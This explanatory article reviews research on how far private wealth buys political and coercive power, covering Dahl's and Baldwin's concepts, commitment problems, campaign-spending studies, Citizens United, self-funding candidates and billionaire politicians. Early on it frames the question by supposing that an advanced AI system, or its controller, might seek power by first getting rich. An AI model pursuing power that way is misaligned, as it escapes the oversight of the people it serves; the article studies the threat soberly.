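# How far private wealth can buy political and coercive power

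## What does it mean to turn money into power?

Conversion, in the study of power, means using one kind of resource to obtain another. A rich person who spends money to win an office, shape a law or hire armed men is attempting a conversion. Adam Smith argued in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a fortune might give its owner the means of acquiring political power, civil or military, but that merely having the fortune did not necessarily convey either. He wrote that it directly conveys "the power of purchasing", a command over whatever labour or products of labour are for sale at the time.

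Opinions differ on how well money can be turned into power. In a 2015 New York Times survey, 84% of respondents said that money has too much influence in political campaigns, and in a 2002 survey, only 13% of US state legislators said that contributions have no effect on the content or passage of bills. Political scientists were much less sure for a long time. *Campaign Finance* (Weschle 2023), a review of the research, describes decades of mostly null results, followed by ten to fifteen years in which better data and methods moved the findings closer to what the public believes. The question matters for AI because an advanced system, or whoever controls one, might try to gain power by first getting rich, and the danger of this depends partly on how much power the money could buy.

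### Power as a difference in what people do

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave a widely used definition: one actor, A, has power over another, B, to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual route has power over the drivers. A man who stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway.

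Dahl expressed the idea as a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's illustration, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for one on television and 0.1 if he does not, so M is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, M is zero, and A has no power over B, however often B does what A wants. In an invented example, a donor gives money to a senator who already had a 90% chance of voting the donor's way, and the gift raises the chance to 92%. The donor will nearly always get the vote he wants, but M is only 0.02.

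Dahl also separated the base of power from its means and its scope. The base is whatever an actor can draw on, such as money, and it is inert until someone uses it. The means are ways of using it, such as a donation, an advertisement or a threat to fund a rival. The scope is the set of responses these can produce.

*Studying Power*, from Who Rules America?, gives the sociologist Max Weber's older definition of power alongside Dahl's. Weber defined power as the chance of realising one's will even against the resistance of others. The reference to resistance helps distinguish coercion from a purchase, which needs a willing seller. Coercive power is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it. Someone who hires soldiers needs their consent, but hopes to use them to make other people comply without consenting.

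Money might buy a say in who holds office, what officials decide, or who commands armed force. Each depends on different people. In a democracy, voters choose who holds office, legislators and regulators make the decisions, and soldiers and police determine who commands them by obeying or refusing orders. Money might also buy access, meaning a meeting with an official or some of the official's attention, which may not affect any decision.

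The kinds of power that money buys can't be added into a single total. Dahl compared his power to make ten students take an exam on a Friday afternoon with the power of the New Haven police over students who parked near his office, about half of whom they could keep from overstaying the limit. He saw no way to say who had more power, because the people and the acts were different. Likewise, the fact that a fortune can win a regulatory exemption is little indication of how much power it could buy over an army.

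### Fungibility, scope and domain

Fungibility is how easily a resource that works in one area can be used in another. The international relations scholar David Baldwin argued that analysts habitually overrate it. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), he wrote that a statement about power has to specify or imply both a scope (which behaviour changes) and a domain (whose behaviour changes). Without them, nobody can tell whether something is a power resource, just as nobody can tell whether an architect has enough materials without knowing whether he plans a birdhouse or a cathedral.

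Apparently strong actors often fail to get their way. Baldwin's preferred explanation was that observers had misjudged what the actors' resources could do, rather than that the actors lacked the skill or will to use them. He wrote that the loser "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but be irrelevant to rescuing the Pueblo, an American ship that North Korea had seized. A resource can even become a liability, as it would for a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack. Money can be a liability in a milder way, because an official who might have helped for nothing may refuse once an offer of cash makes the help a crime.

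Money is still useful in politics. Baldwin expected it to rank high among power resources, along with time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises. But he argued that economic resources are much easier to convert into one another than political ones. The owner of an oil field can convert it into a factory without much trouble, while a state that can deter atomic attack will have difficulty converting that ability into leadership of the Third World.

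*Money and Power* (Baldwin, 1971) argues that politics has no equivalent of money that is as widely accepted. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no currency, each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. With a currency, each good has a single price and a seller can accept payment from anyone. Political exchange is closer to barter. A buyer has to find someone who has what he wants and wants what he offers, and they have no prices to help them judge a fair trade. The nearest political equivalents of money that Baldwin could find were badges, titles and votes, which work only within narrow limits. He suspected that these limits are a good thing. In a totalitarian state, membership of the ruling party may bring compliance at home, in shops and on the street, while constitutional government confines each office to its own business.

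Purchasing power has a scope and a domain too, although people with money rarely notice this in an ordinary shop. Baldwin gave atomic bombs, nerve gas and certain kinds of friendship as examples of things outside its scope.

Baldwin's argument is conceptual, and he supported it with episodes from foreign policy rather than measurements. General conclusions become hard to reach if every combination of buyer, seller and favour needs its own analysis. He accepted that theories would be less economical, but replied that an analyst can define the contexts as broadly or as narrowly as the purpose requires. For private wealth, a fairly coarse division into offices, decisions and armed force is probably enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

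### Four conditions for a purchase

An attempt to buy power fails if no one able to deliver it is willing to sell, if the buyer cannot afford the price, if there is no way to enforce delivery, or if the buyer cannot keep what he bought.

Finding someone able to deliver is difficult because the person who appears to decide may not be the one who does. Dahl imagined a company whose president announces every new policy, but only after the head of sales has proposed it to him. He also imagined a senator who always follows a more powerful colleague. A buyer who pays the follower gets one vote, and loses even that if the leader changes his mind. Often no single person can deliver, since one legislator cannot guarantee that a bill passes and an election has as many potential sellers as voters. Those who can deliver may also be unwilling, because law and custom forbid many of these sales and some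 officials would refuse anyway.

Whether a buyer can afford the price depends on rivals as well as on the buyer's fortune. Groups on both sides of an issue often give money, and Weschle notes that their gifts may cancel out. Even a buyer who can outbid everyone for a favour has no reason to do so if the favour is worth less than the bid.

No court will enforce a bargain that trades money for political favors, so neither side can rely on the other's promise. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. If a donor who wants a tax exemption pays before the election, the candidate can take the money, win, and vote against the exemption. If the donor waits until after the legislature has voted on the exemption, the legislator has to trust him to pay for something he already has. Someone buying bread avoids this problem because he pays as he takes the loaf, and he has legal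 recourse if it is bad.

Repeated dealing can partly replace a court in enforcing bargains between donors and legislators. A donor who feels cheated can stop giving, and a legislator can turn away a group that funded the other side. McCarty and Rothenberg (1996), in *Commitment and the campaign contribution contract*, doubted that these threats are strong in the US Congress. They argued that commitment problems make long-term relationships between members and organised interests extremely difficult, and hypothesised that a group that has favoured the loser does not have to pay for its mistake at the next election to regain the winner's favour. If winners forgive that easily, legislators can do little to hold groups to a bargain by threatening to turn them away.

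Laboratory evidence supports the general mechanism. In theory, if nothing impeded bargaining, people would agree on efficient policies whoever held the bargaining power. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports an experiment on what happens when players cannot bind themselves to a bargain. Groups did better when players had more opportunities to commit, even when those opportunities were unequally distributed. The experiment concerned bargains that benefit the group, and it does not estimate how much a donor loses to broken promises in a real legislature. But the difficulty of making binding promises applies to corrupt bargains as much as to useful ones.

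The buyer must also keep the power he bought. Terms of office end, and a later legislature can repeal what an earlier one enacted. Baldwin observed that a man in a police uniform can exercise a policeman's power without being one, "at least for a while". He also took up the sociologist Talcott Parsons's comparison between political support and bank deposits. A leader can commit more support than he could produce on demand, as a bank lends out its deposits, and a loss of confidence can lead everyone to demand what they were promised at once. Power that depends on other people's continued cooperation is vulnerable to such a run, however much the buyer paid for it.

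### Contributions, independent spending and lobbying

In the United States, money can legally enter politics in several ways. A contribution goes directly to a candidate or party, and the law usually caps it. A political action committee, or PAC, pools donations, for example from a company's employees, and passes them on. An independent expenditure is money spent on campaigning for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign, and court rulings have left it uncapped. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures. Furst, Johnson and Pardue (2026) contrast parties, which have to build coalitions broad enough to win elections, with super PACs, which never have to face the voters or hold a coalition together beyond a single election. Lobbying means pressing a case directly with officials, usually through paid professionals, and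 is separate from campaign spending. Hall and Deardorff (2006) put spending on lobbying Congress at over a billion dollars a year, more than interest groups then spent on PAC contributions and independent expenditures combined in congressional campaigns.

Contributions and independent expenditures differ in what the spender controls. A contributor gives up control of the money and hopes for gratitude. Someone who makes an independent expenditure chooses the message and can check that the advertisement ran, but the candidate has promised nothing in return. Campaign finance rules vary considerably between countries. Of the 118 countries in Weschle's survey, all rated free or partly free, about 65% limited candidates' spending in 2020, while about 60% set no limit on candidates' contributions to their own campaigns. Research covers this variety poorly. More than two-thirds of the articles on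 campaign finance that seven leading journals published between 2013 and 2022 dealt with the United States.

### Why winners' money proves little

Winning candidates often have more money than losing ones. The money may help them win, but donors also like to back likely winners. A third factor, such as a candidate's talent or years in office, may bring in both money and votes.

Dahl ran into the same difficulty when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by influence, using recorded votes from 1946 to 1954. Their method rated a senator highly if bills tended to pass when he voted for them and fail when he voted against them. A senator who took no position beforehand, guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would have ranked first, even though he had no power over the Senate and was instead under its influence. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A donor who gives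 only to sure winners is also always on the winning side, possibly without having any influence.

Donors have good reason to behave this way. Some give to help their side win, but those who want access gain little from funding a loser. Weschle cites a 2014 study in which Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall measured how winning affects later donations. They compared places where a party narrowly won with places where it narrowly lost. Chance largely settles such close races, so the two groups should be alike in almost every other respect, and a later difference in donations can be attributed to the victory. Winning raised the party's share of contributions in the next election cycle by 20 to 25 percentage points.

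A comparison like this is a quasi-experiment, which uses an accident of law, geography or a close result instead of random assignment. To find out whether money wins votes, researchers need the reverse case, in which spending changes for a reason unrelated to the candidate's prospects. For example, a court might strike down a spending limit that only some states had, or a television signal might carry one district's advertisements into another. Researchers can also follow the same people over time. Two studies in Weschle's review found that legislators who join an important committee receive more money from the interests it affects, and less once they leave.

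A true experiment assigns the treatment at random, so that on average the two groups differ only in the treatment. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) ran one using requests for meetings, and Weschle reports that legislators were much more likely to agree to meet campaign donors than local constituents who had not donated. This is good evidence that donations buy access, though it doesn't show that they change how legislators vote.

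Raw correlations can also make money look weaker than it is. An incumbent who fears defeat may raise and spend more than a safe one, which would make heavy spending look like a cause of losing. When both sides of an issue give money, their gifts may offset each other, so the result shows no effect even though each side might have done much worse without giving.

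## How much does campaign spending change election results?

The candidate who spends more wins over 90% of US House races, according to Center for Responsive Politics figures cited in LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*. Money may not be why they win, since donors prefer likely winners. Political scientists have tried for about fifty years to isolate spending's effect on results. Better controls have often shrunk the estimates, sometimes by a factor of about ten, although studies of changes in campaign law point to larger effects.

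### Incumbents and challengers

*The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (Gary Jacobson, 1978) analysed the 1972 and 1974 House and Senate elections and found that spending by challengers affected the outcome much more than spending by incumbents. Jacobson's explanation was that voters already know the incumbent, while a challenger has to spend money to become known. Surveys of which candidates voters could recall supported this explanation. For years afterwards, most political scientists held that incumbents gained few votes by spending.

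The same pattern could arise even if spending helped challengers and incumbents equally, because strong challengers attract more money and incumbents spend most when they are in trouble. Jacobson tried to correct for this with two-stage least squares, which first predicts each candidate's spending from some factor that should affect votes only through spending, and then relates the votes to the predicted spending. The correction is unreliable if the factor affects votes in other ways, and few things affect a candidate's budget without also affecting his popularity.

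Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno used a different factor to predict incumbents' spending in the 1978 House elections, their spending in the previous election, and controlled for the challenger's quality. They found that incumbents' spending had a substantial effect, in some circumstances as large as that of challengers' spending. Jacobson replied in 1990 that their model had weaknesses and that new evidence strongly reinforced the conventional finding. Past spending is an imperfect factor because an incumbent who is weak year after year may spend heavily every time. In Senate estimates that predicted spending from factors such as a candidate's personal wealth, the effects of incumbents' and challengers' spending were roughly equal.

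Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, avoided the search for a factor by looking at House contests in which the same two candidates met more than once. The reasoning is easy to write down. Suppose that a challenger's vote share is

V = a + bS + e

where S is the challenger's spending, b is the effect of spending, a is everything about the candidates and the district that stays the same, and e is everything else. Subtracting the first contest from the second removes a:

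V₂ − V₁ = b(S₂ − S₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that the challenger's charm and the district's usual party leaning would not bias his estimates, even if they couldn't be measured. He found that the effect of challenger spending was about a tenth of earlier estimates. He concluded that spending had an extremely small effect on House elections, whoever did the spending.

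Subtracting one contest's results from the other's does not remove the effects of things that change between them. If a scandal hits the incumbent before the rematch, the challenger may gain both donations and votes from it, and the votes will look like an effect of the donations. Rematches are also unusual because many voters have already heard of the challenger by the second contest, so his spending can add less to his name recognition than a newcomer's would. If Jacobson was right about why challengers' spending works, it should work poorly in Levitt's sample.

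### Field experiments on persuasion

A campaign can gain votes by persuasion, which changes whom people support, or by mobilisation, which gets existing supporters to the polls. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, focused on persuasion. They combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies they ran with the canvassing organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on voters' choices in a general election was zero.

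Most of the new studies followed the same steps. Working America recruited voters by mail for online surveys that covered many subjects, so that the questions about candidates would not stand out. Canvassers then knocked on these voters' doors and opened every conversation the same way. Once they had identified the voter, they delivered either a persuasive message or an unrelated one, randomly assigned beforehand. Later surveys compared the two groups, counting only people who had answered the door. A rival campaign could not cancel the effect by responding only to the persuasion group, because it could not know who had received which message.

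Kalla and Broockman's best guess, based on existing experiments, was that campaign contact within two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. Their most optimistic estimate was one in 175. When they included their own studies, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). Incompetent canvassers are an unlikely explanation for these small effects, since the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary and turnout by about 2 points in North Carolina in 2016.

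They found two exceptions. One was contact long before election day, which often persuaded people for a while. Four studies tracked whether the effect lasted. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, and only those in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Campaign contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Contact near the election |
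|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state special election, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

The television figures come from an experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) with the campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas. According to Spenkuch and Toniatti's *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), the researchers randomised the timing of an advertising campaign across 18 media markets, eleven months before the 2006 election, and surveyed voters as it ran. Perry's support rose considerably, but nearly all of the gain disappeared within one or two weeks. Early advertising therefore has a mostly temporary effect on voters' opinions of a candidate.

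The other exception occurred when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and a campaign worked hard to find the voters who would object to it. In the 2008 Senate race in Oregon, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who agreed with it. Many of them didn't know that the Republican incumbent did not consistently support abortion rights. The letters corrected their beliefs and moved their votes by about 4 points. Most campaigns can't copy this, because most voters don't answer surveys and few candidates disagree so strongly with their state's voters on an issue those voters care about and easily understand. Kalla and Broockman also warned that the few positive results like this could be flukes.

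The experimental evidence has gaps that matter for a rich spender. Most of the experiments measured the effect of one additional contact rather than an entire campaign, and many effects too small to detect could add up. The experiments also covered mail, phone calls and canvassing much better than television, on which campaigns spend far more.

### Television at the edge of a media market

American television stations sell political advertising by media market, a group of counties that receive the same local stations. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, used the borders of these markets to study more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. For example, Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania are largely rural neighbours that each gave Mitt Romney about 58% of their vote in 2012, but Indiana County receives Pittsburgh's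 stations and Cambria County receives those of Johnstown and Altoona. Campaigns buy time on Pittsburgh's stations to reach voters in Pittsburgh, so the difference in how much advertising the two counties see has little to do with the counties themselves.

For a pair of neighbouring counties A and B in a given year, the comparison is roughly

V(A) − V(B) = c + β[L(A) − L(B)] + error

V is the Democratic share of the two-party vote, and L is the Democratic lead in hundreds of ads aired over the last two months. The constant c is the usual difference between the two counties, and β is the effect of a 100-ad lead. Anything that moves both counties together in a given year, such as a popular candidate or a national swing, cancels out.

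The estimated effect depends heavily on the study design. In presidential elections, a simple comparison of counties that adjusts only for the year gives an effect of 0.158 points per 100 ads, while the border comparison gives 0.018. Most of the apparent effect arose because campaigns advertised where they were already doing well. Sides and colleagues also checked whether future advertising predicted current results, which would mean that something else was driving both, and found that it did not.

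A lead of 100 ads raised a candidate's vote share far more in races lower on the ballot. The table gives the border estimates in points of two-party vote share. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

| Office | Gain from a 100-ad lead | Lead that overturns a one-point margin | Average ads aired per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 | about 2,800 | about 1,400 |
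| US Senate | 0.038 | about 1,300 | about 1,500 |
| Governor | 0.055 | about 900 | about 1,600 |
| US House | 0.084 | about 600 | about 350 |
| State attorney general | 0.192 | about 260 | about 270 |
| State treasurer | 0.352 | about 140 | about 80 |

To see where the third column comes from, suppose a presidential candidate is losing a state by 49.5% to 50.5%. Gaining half a point of vote share closes the one-point gap, because his opponent loses the same half point. Each 100-ad lead adds 0.018 points to his share, so he needs a lead of about 2,800 ads (0.5 ÷ 0.018 × 100) over the last two months. He needs that lead in every media market in the state, or a larger one in some markets to make up for the others. If his opponent airs the average 1,400 ads, he has to air 4,200. A candidate for state treasurer in the same position needs a lead of only about 140, which means about 220 ads against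 an opponent's 80.

These sums assume that the opponent does nothing, but what counts is the lead. If the opponent answers a fraction r of the extra ads, the number of extra ads needed becomes

0.5 / [β(1 − r)]

again in hundreds. An opponent who answers four ads out of every five multiplies the requirement by five, to about 14,000 for the presidential candidate and 700 for the would-be treasurer. An opponent who answers all of them makes the task impossible at any price. In presidential races both sides usually have the money to reply, and Sides and colleagues report that candidates who advertise very heavily rarely gain much of a lead, because the two sides typically match each other. In a treasurer's race, the opponent may have no money with which to answer a sudden 140 ads.

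The cost per vote is also lower further down the ballot, at about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. At $365 per vote, a $10 million advantage in one state would bring a presidential candidate about 27,000 votes. That would have tipped Michigan or Wisconsin in 2016, but only because those states were extremely close. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimates for the 2004 to 2012 presidential elections, which use the same borders and better viewership data, are similar in size. They found that seeing about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other moved the margin in an average county by about half a percentage point.

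The two teams disagree about how the ads work. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared the turnout records of registered partisans living near each other on opposite sides of a border, and concluded that much of the effect came from changing which party's supporters voted. Sides and colleagues found little sign of this. They reasoned that if a presidential campaign's ads brought out one party's supporters, the ads should also help that party's candidates for the Senate and for governor, but in the border counties they did not. Ads that worked through turnout should also be about equally effective for every office, but the estimates differ by a factor of almost twenty. Persuasion seems the better explanation for lower offices, while the effects in presidential races are so small that either explanation could be right.

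### Reconciling the two sets of results

The experiments can average zero even if the television estimates are right, mainly because the estimated television effects are tiny. In a presidential race, a 100-ad lead changes the choice of about one voter in 5,500. No field experiment on persuasion is nearly precise enough to detect that. Kalla and Broockman's review includes two television experiments that took place within two months of a general election. One had a confidence interval from about −2.2 to 1.4 points, wide enough to include the effect of several thousand ads. The border studies can detect much smaller effects because they use thousands of county results over many elections.

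An experiment on one letter or visit estimates the effect of one additional contact, while the border studies estimate how much a two-month advertising advantage changes the vote on election day. Sides and colleagues found that ads aired in September and October affected the November vote but ads aired in the summer did not, which is consistent with the rapid fading of ad effects in the Texas experiment.

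Kalla and Broockman found no persuasion in general elections at any level of government, but Sides and colleagues found effects at every level, with the largest in obscure state offices. The experiments behind the first finding include few races for such offices and little television, so the border estimates behind the second are probably the better guide there. A reasonable reading of both is that general-election advertising moves votes, but too few in prominent races to decide anything except a very close contest.

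Digital advertising also appears to have little effect. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove political ads from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. The study had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarisation. For opinions of Donald Trump, the researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.024 standard deviations.

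Of the presidential ads that Facebook users in the comparison group saw, 46% were for fundraising and only 26% for persuasion, and campaigns aimed most of the ads at their own supporters. The participants were volunteers, and the election was one of the most heavily covered and polarised in recent American history. The ads were also cheap, so they could win more votes per dollar than television even if their effect was too small for the experiment to detect. A research brief from the Cato Institute gives an upper limit of 30 net votes per $1,000 from the same experiment, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 votes per $1,000 for television. This evidence is about fixed messages, so it may not apply to chatbots that can argue back.

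### Changes in the law

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that corporations and unions may make unlimited independent expenditures. The decision overrode bans in 23 states and left the law unchanged in the other 27. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of lifting the bans by subtracting the change in election results in the 27 states from the change in the 23, a method called difference-in-differences. The estimate is valid if results in the two groups would have changed in parallel without the decision.

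Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, in *After Citizens United*, made this comparison for state legislatures and found strong evidence that lifting the bans helped Republican candidates, which also made the legislatures more conservative. Craig (2017), in *How "Citizens United" Changed Our Politics*, reports their estimate as a gain of three to four points in Republican vote share. The Monkey Cage's *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats in U.S. state legislatures* (2017) puts the gain in seats at about five points. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, reports that Republicans' electoral success rose by 4 to 11 points across state legislative and governors' races. It adds that outside spending grew about twice as much in the states that had to drop their bans as elsewhere.

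Three or four points of vote share is a large effect compared with the television estimates. For a state treasurer candidate, going from an unusually large advertising deficit to an unusually large lead added only about 1.5 points. One reason for the difference may be that the new money favored Republicans. Balles (2024), in *The Impact of Citizens United*, found that lifting the bans raised the Republican share of television ads in races for governor by 11 percentage points, and by 16 points in states that had banned only corporate spending. He also found more attack ads and signs that some voters stayed home. Another possible reason is that voters usually know little about state legislative candidates, and money seems to help unfamiliar candidates most.

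The timing of the ruling weakens the comparison. The first elections after it, in November 2010, were a Republican landslide, and in many states the winners then redrew the districts. If the states with bans were more likely to swing Republican for some other reason, the method would attribute that difference to money. The direction of the effect looks solid, since the seats, votes and advertising all moved the same way, but its size is less certain.

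Bans on corporate contributions, as distinct from independent expenditures, show a similar pattern. *Systemic Effects of Campaign Spending* (2015) found that state bans had a large effect on how well parties did across whole legislatures. Studying whole legislatures makes sense because a party can move money from a safe seat to a doubtful one, and a study of single races would miss much of that benefit.

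Many democracies outside the United States, including France, cap what candidates may spend. *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (Cagé and Bekkouche, 2018) studied about 45,000 candidates in French elections from 1993 to 2014. One test used a 1995 ban on donations from companies and other legal entities, which cut the income only of candidates who had relied on such donations, for a reason unrelated to their popularity. Spending won votes in both parliamentary and municipal elections. In parliamentary elections, a vote cost about €6 for the mainstream right and the Greens, and €11 to €16 for the Socialists. The price was much higher for the far right, whose spending had no effect distinguishable from zero in most estimates. In municipal elections, a vote cost €25 to €29.

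These prices are far below the American ones, and Cagé and Bekkouche suggest that spending caps are one reason. Where the law keeps budgets small, an extra euro still reaches voters who have heard little. But the countries also differ in other ways. France has many parties and bans paid political advertising on radio and television, so French candidates spend mainly on printed material.

The effect of the caps themselves on results is harder to determine. In French local elections, districts with more than 9,000 inhabitants have both a spending limit and public reimbursement of campaign costs, while smaller districts have neither. *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes* (Broberg, Pons and Tricaud, 2022) compared districts just above and just below the threshold. In departmental elections, the rules made races more competitive and incumbents less likely to be re-elected. The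 paper attributed this to the reimbursement, which gave poorer candidates money, rather than to the limits. It found no such effects in municipal elections, where candidates already spent more.

Britain has limited candidates' spending since 1883. Between 1857 and 2017, the average parliamentary candidate's budget fell from many years of household earnings to about a fifth of one year's. The correlation between candidates' share of local spending and their votes nevertheless grew from the 1880s to the 1990s, then dropped after 2000. Over the whole period, when the same candidate ran at different times, each extra percentage point in their share of constituency spending was associated with about 1.1% more votes relative to abstentions, or on average about 119 votes for €905. The spending may not have caused the extra votes, because a candidate whose prospects improve may attract both more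 money and more votes.

The growth of local media seems to have strengthened the link between spending and votes. In the late 1970s a freeze on new radio licences left some British constituencies with a local commercial station and others without one. An extra point of spending share went with 1.2% more votes where there was full coverage and 0.3% where there was none, even though candidates could not buy radio advertising. Local stations probably spread word of the campaigning that the money had paid for. The effect of a given sum therefore depends on the media available, and a spending cap set in one decade may be too loose or too tight in the next.

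Advertising may matter more in younger democracies than in any of these countries. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite a few well-designed studies that found large effects there, including work on television time in Brazilian elections for governor.

### Diminishing returns and party loyalty

An extra dollar of campaign spending helps a candidate less when more voters already know them. Suppose each ad reaches 1% of the people who have not yet heard of a candidate. If 40% of voters don't know the challenger, his first ad informs 0.4% of the electorate. If only 5% don't know the incumbent, her first ad informs 0.05%. The marginal return on her next dollar is close to zero, even if the average return on the money that made her famous was excellent.

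Sides and colleagues report that only 1% of respondents in the American National Election Study could not rate the presidential candidates, compared with 20% for Senate candidates and 31% for House candidates. Advertising reduced the number of "don't know" answers much more in House and Senate races than in presidential ones. This supports Jacobson's old explanation that challengers gain more from spending because voters know less about them, even if his estimates are flawed.

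Within a single race, the returns to advertising diminish slowly. Sides and colleagues found that vote share rises almost in a straight line with the advertising lead and flattens only at very high volumes of advertising. Spenkuch and Toniatti also found roughly constant returns. One possible reason is that the effects of ads fade, so campaigns must keep replacing what voters have forgotten. In races at the top of the ballot, advertising is wasted mostly because the opponent's advertising offsets it. Two well-funded candidates can each double their advertising and leave the result unchanged, but neither can safely stop, because the other would then gain a lead.

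Party loyalty also limits how much campaign spending can change results. Kalla and Broockman argue that most American voters now agree with their own party on the issues they care about, so an advertisement can give them few reasons to leave it. Near a general election, voters have also heard the case for both sides, and the party label on the ballot influences them more than most of what a campaign could add. If this argument is right, persuasion should work where the label is missing, and in the experiments it did work in primaries and ballot measure campaigns.

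In one of the North Carolina experiments, in 2016, canvassers left the same voters with printed material about the race for governor, in which the candidates had party labels, and a race for the state supreme court, which was officially nonpartisan. The material raised support for the endorsed court candidate by about 9 points. The estimate for the governor's race was less than half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Kalla and Broockman concluded that an interest group's threat to spend money against a sitting politician may be more credible in the primary than in the general election.

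## Can one very rich spender decide an election?

Campaign advertising has small effects on average in prominent races, but a billionaire can far outspend an ordinary campaign, or spend suddenly in a race where nobody can afford to respond. Very rich people have run for office themselves, funded other candidates, built super PACs around a single issue, fought ballot measures and bought news organisations. In the United States, they have lost many of the most expensive contests they entered. They have done better at stopping new laws, and owning a news channel may move more votes than any advertising campaign.

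### Candidates who pay for themselves

A rich person who runs for office avoids the commitment problem, since he does not have to trust a politician to return a favour. But American candidates who fund themselves usually lose. The political scientist Jennifer Steen established this for Congress in *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* (2006). According to Truthout, she found that candidates' odds of winning fell, on average, as they spent more, even among those with political experience. In 2018, 41 candidates put at least $1 million into their own campaigns, and nine won. A record 69 candidates for federal office did so in 2026, and about two-thirds lost before the general election, as NOTUS reported in *Self-Funders Are Still Terrible at Getting Themselves Elected* (2026). David Trone, a former congressman from Maryland, spent about $25 million of his own money on a Democratic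 primary and lost by 7 points.

Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, made the most expensive attempt. He spent more than $1 billion of his own money in about 100 days seeking the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, more than all his rivals together reported spending. He won 55 delegates and only one contest, American Samoa, according to Siegel and Kim of ABC News. Tom Steyer, another billionaire, spent about $340 million seeking the same nomination and also lost. Poor strategy may explain part of Bloomberg's result, since he skipped the first states to vote, but he could afford 2,400 staff and as much advertising as he wanted.

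Candidates who raise more from donors win much more often than candidates who put in large sums of their own. Brown (2009), in *Campaign Spending and Spurious Correlations*, compared the two kinds of money in races for governor from 1998 to 2006. In 15 of these races, exactly one candidate put in $1 million or more of his own money, and that candidate won three times (20%). The major-party candidate who raised more from other people won over 83% of the time. This suggests that money does not win votes simply by paying for advertisements and staff, because then its source should not matter.

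Brown's explanation is that donors avoid hopeless candidates. In his model, a donor gives only if

pB − C > 0

where B is the benefit the donor hopes for, p is the probability that the gift brings it about, and C is the cost of the gift. For a hopeless candidate p is close to zero, whether the donor wants access or a different result, so anyone who raises a lot of money probably had a good chance already. A candidate who writes himself a cheque has not passed this test. Fundraising may also build support directly. Steen told InDepthNH that asking people for money means asking them to support you, so a candidate with 1,000 contributors has also gained 1,000 supporters.

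Brown concluded that the correlation between spending and votes is largely spurious, but his comparison can't prove that. He himself argues that struggling candidates put in their own money because donors won't give. This makes personal money look less effective than it is, just as incumbents' spending looks less effective because they spend heavily when they are in danger of losing. The low win rates are good evidence that a fortune rarely rescues a weak candidate, but they don't measure how much worse the same candidate would have done without it.

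Billionaire candidates do much better worldwide. In *Billionaire Politicians*, Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2023) traced the political careers of 2,072 people on the Forbes list of billionaires. They found that 242 (11.7%) had sought or held formal office, and that billionaires had won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered (80%). They suggest that billionaires succeed because they can pay for expensive campaigns, many own media companies, and they can wait for a race that suits them.

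The third reason makes the 80% hard to interpret, because a candidate who enters only promising races will win most of them whether or not his money helps. The count also treats each election separately, so a billionaire who keeps winning re-election adds a win each time. One French billionaire, Serge Dassault, sought or held 16 posts. The figure also covers many political systems, while the American studies cover everyone who spent heavily on their own campaigns, including people with a few million dollars and no political experience.

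Only 3.7% of American billionaires had sought or held office, compared with about 5% across all democracies and about 29% across autocracies. Krcmaric and colleagues suspect that the rich enter politics in autocracies mainly to protect their fortunes, and that in democracies they have easier ways to get what they want. China had the highest rate of any country with many billionaires, but almost all of its billionaires in office sit in bodies that approve decisions the Communist Party has already made, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that billionaires hold much power.

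### Elon Musk's donations

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election, according to federal filings reported by Wright and Leeds-Matthews of CNN. His super PAC, America PAC, spent around $200 million, mostly from his donations, to help elect Donald Trump (Fortune 2024). It focused on people who rarely or never voted. That March, the Federal Election Commission had ruled that super PACs could coordinate canvassing with campaigns, although they are usually barred from coordinating their spending. Trump's campaign could therefore leave much of its canvassing to a group that could accept unlimited donations.

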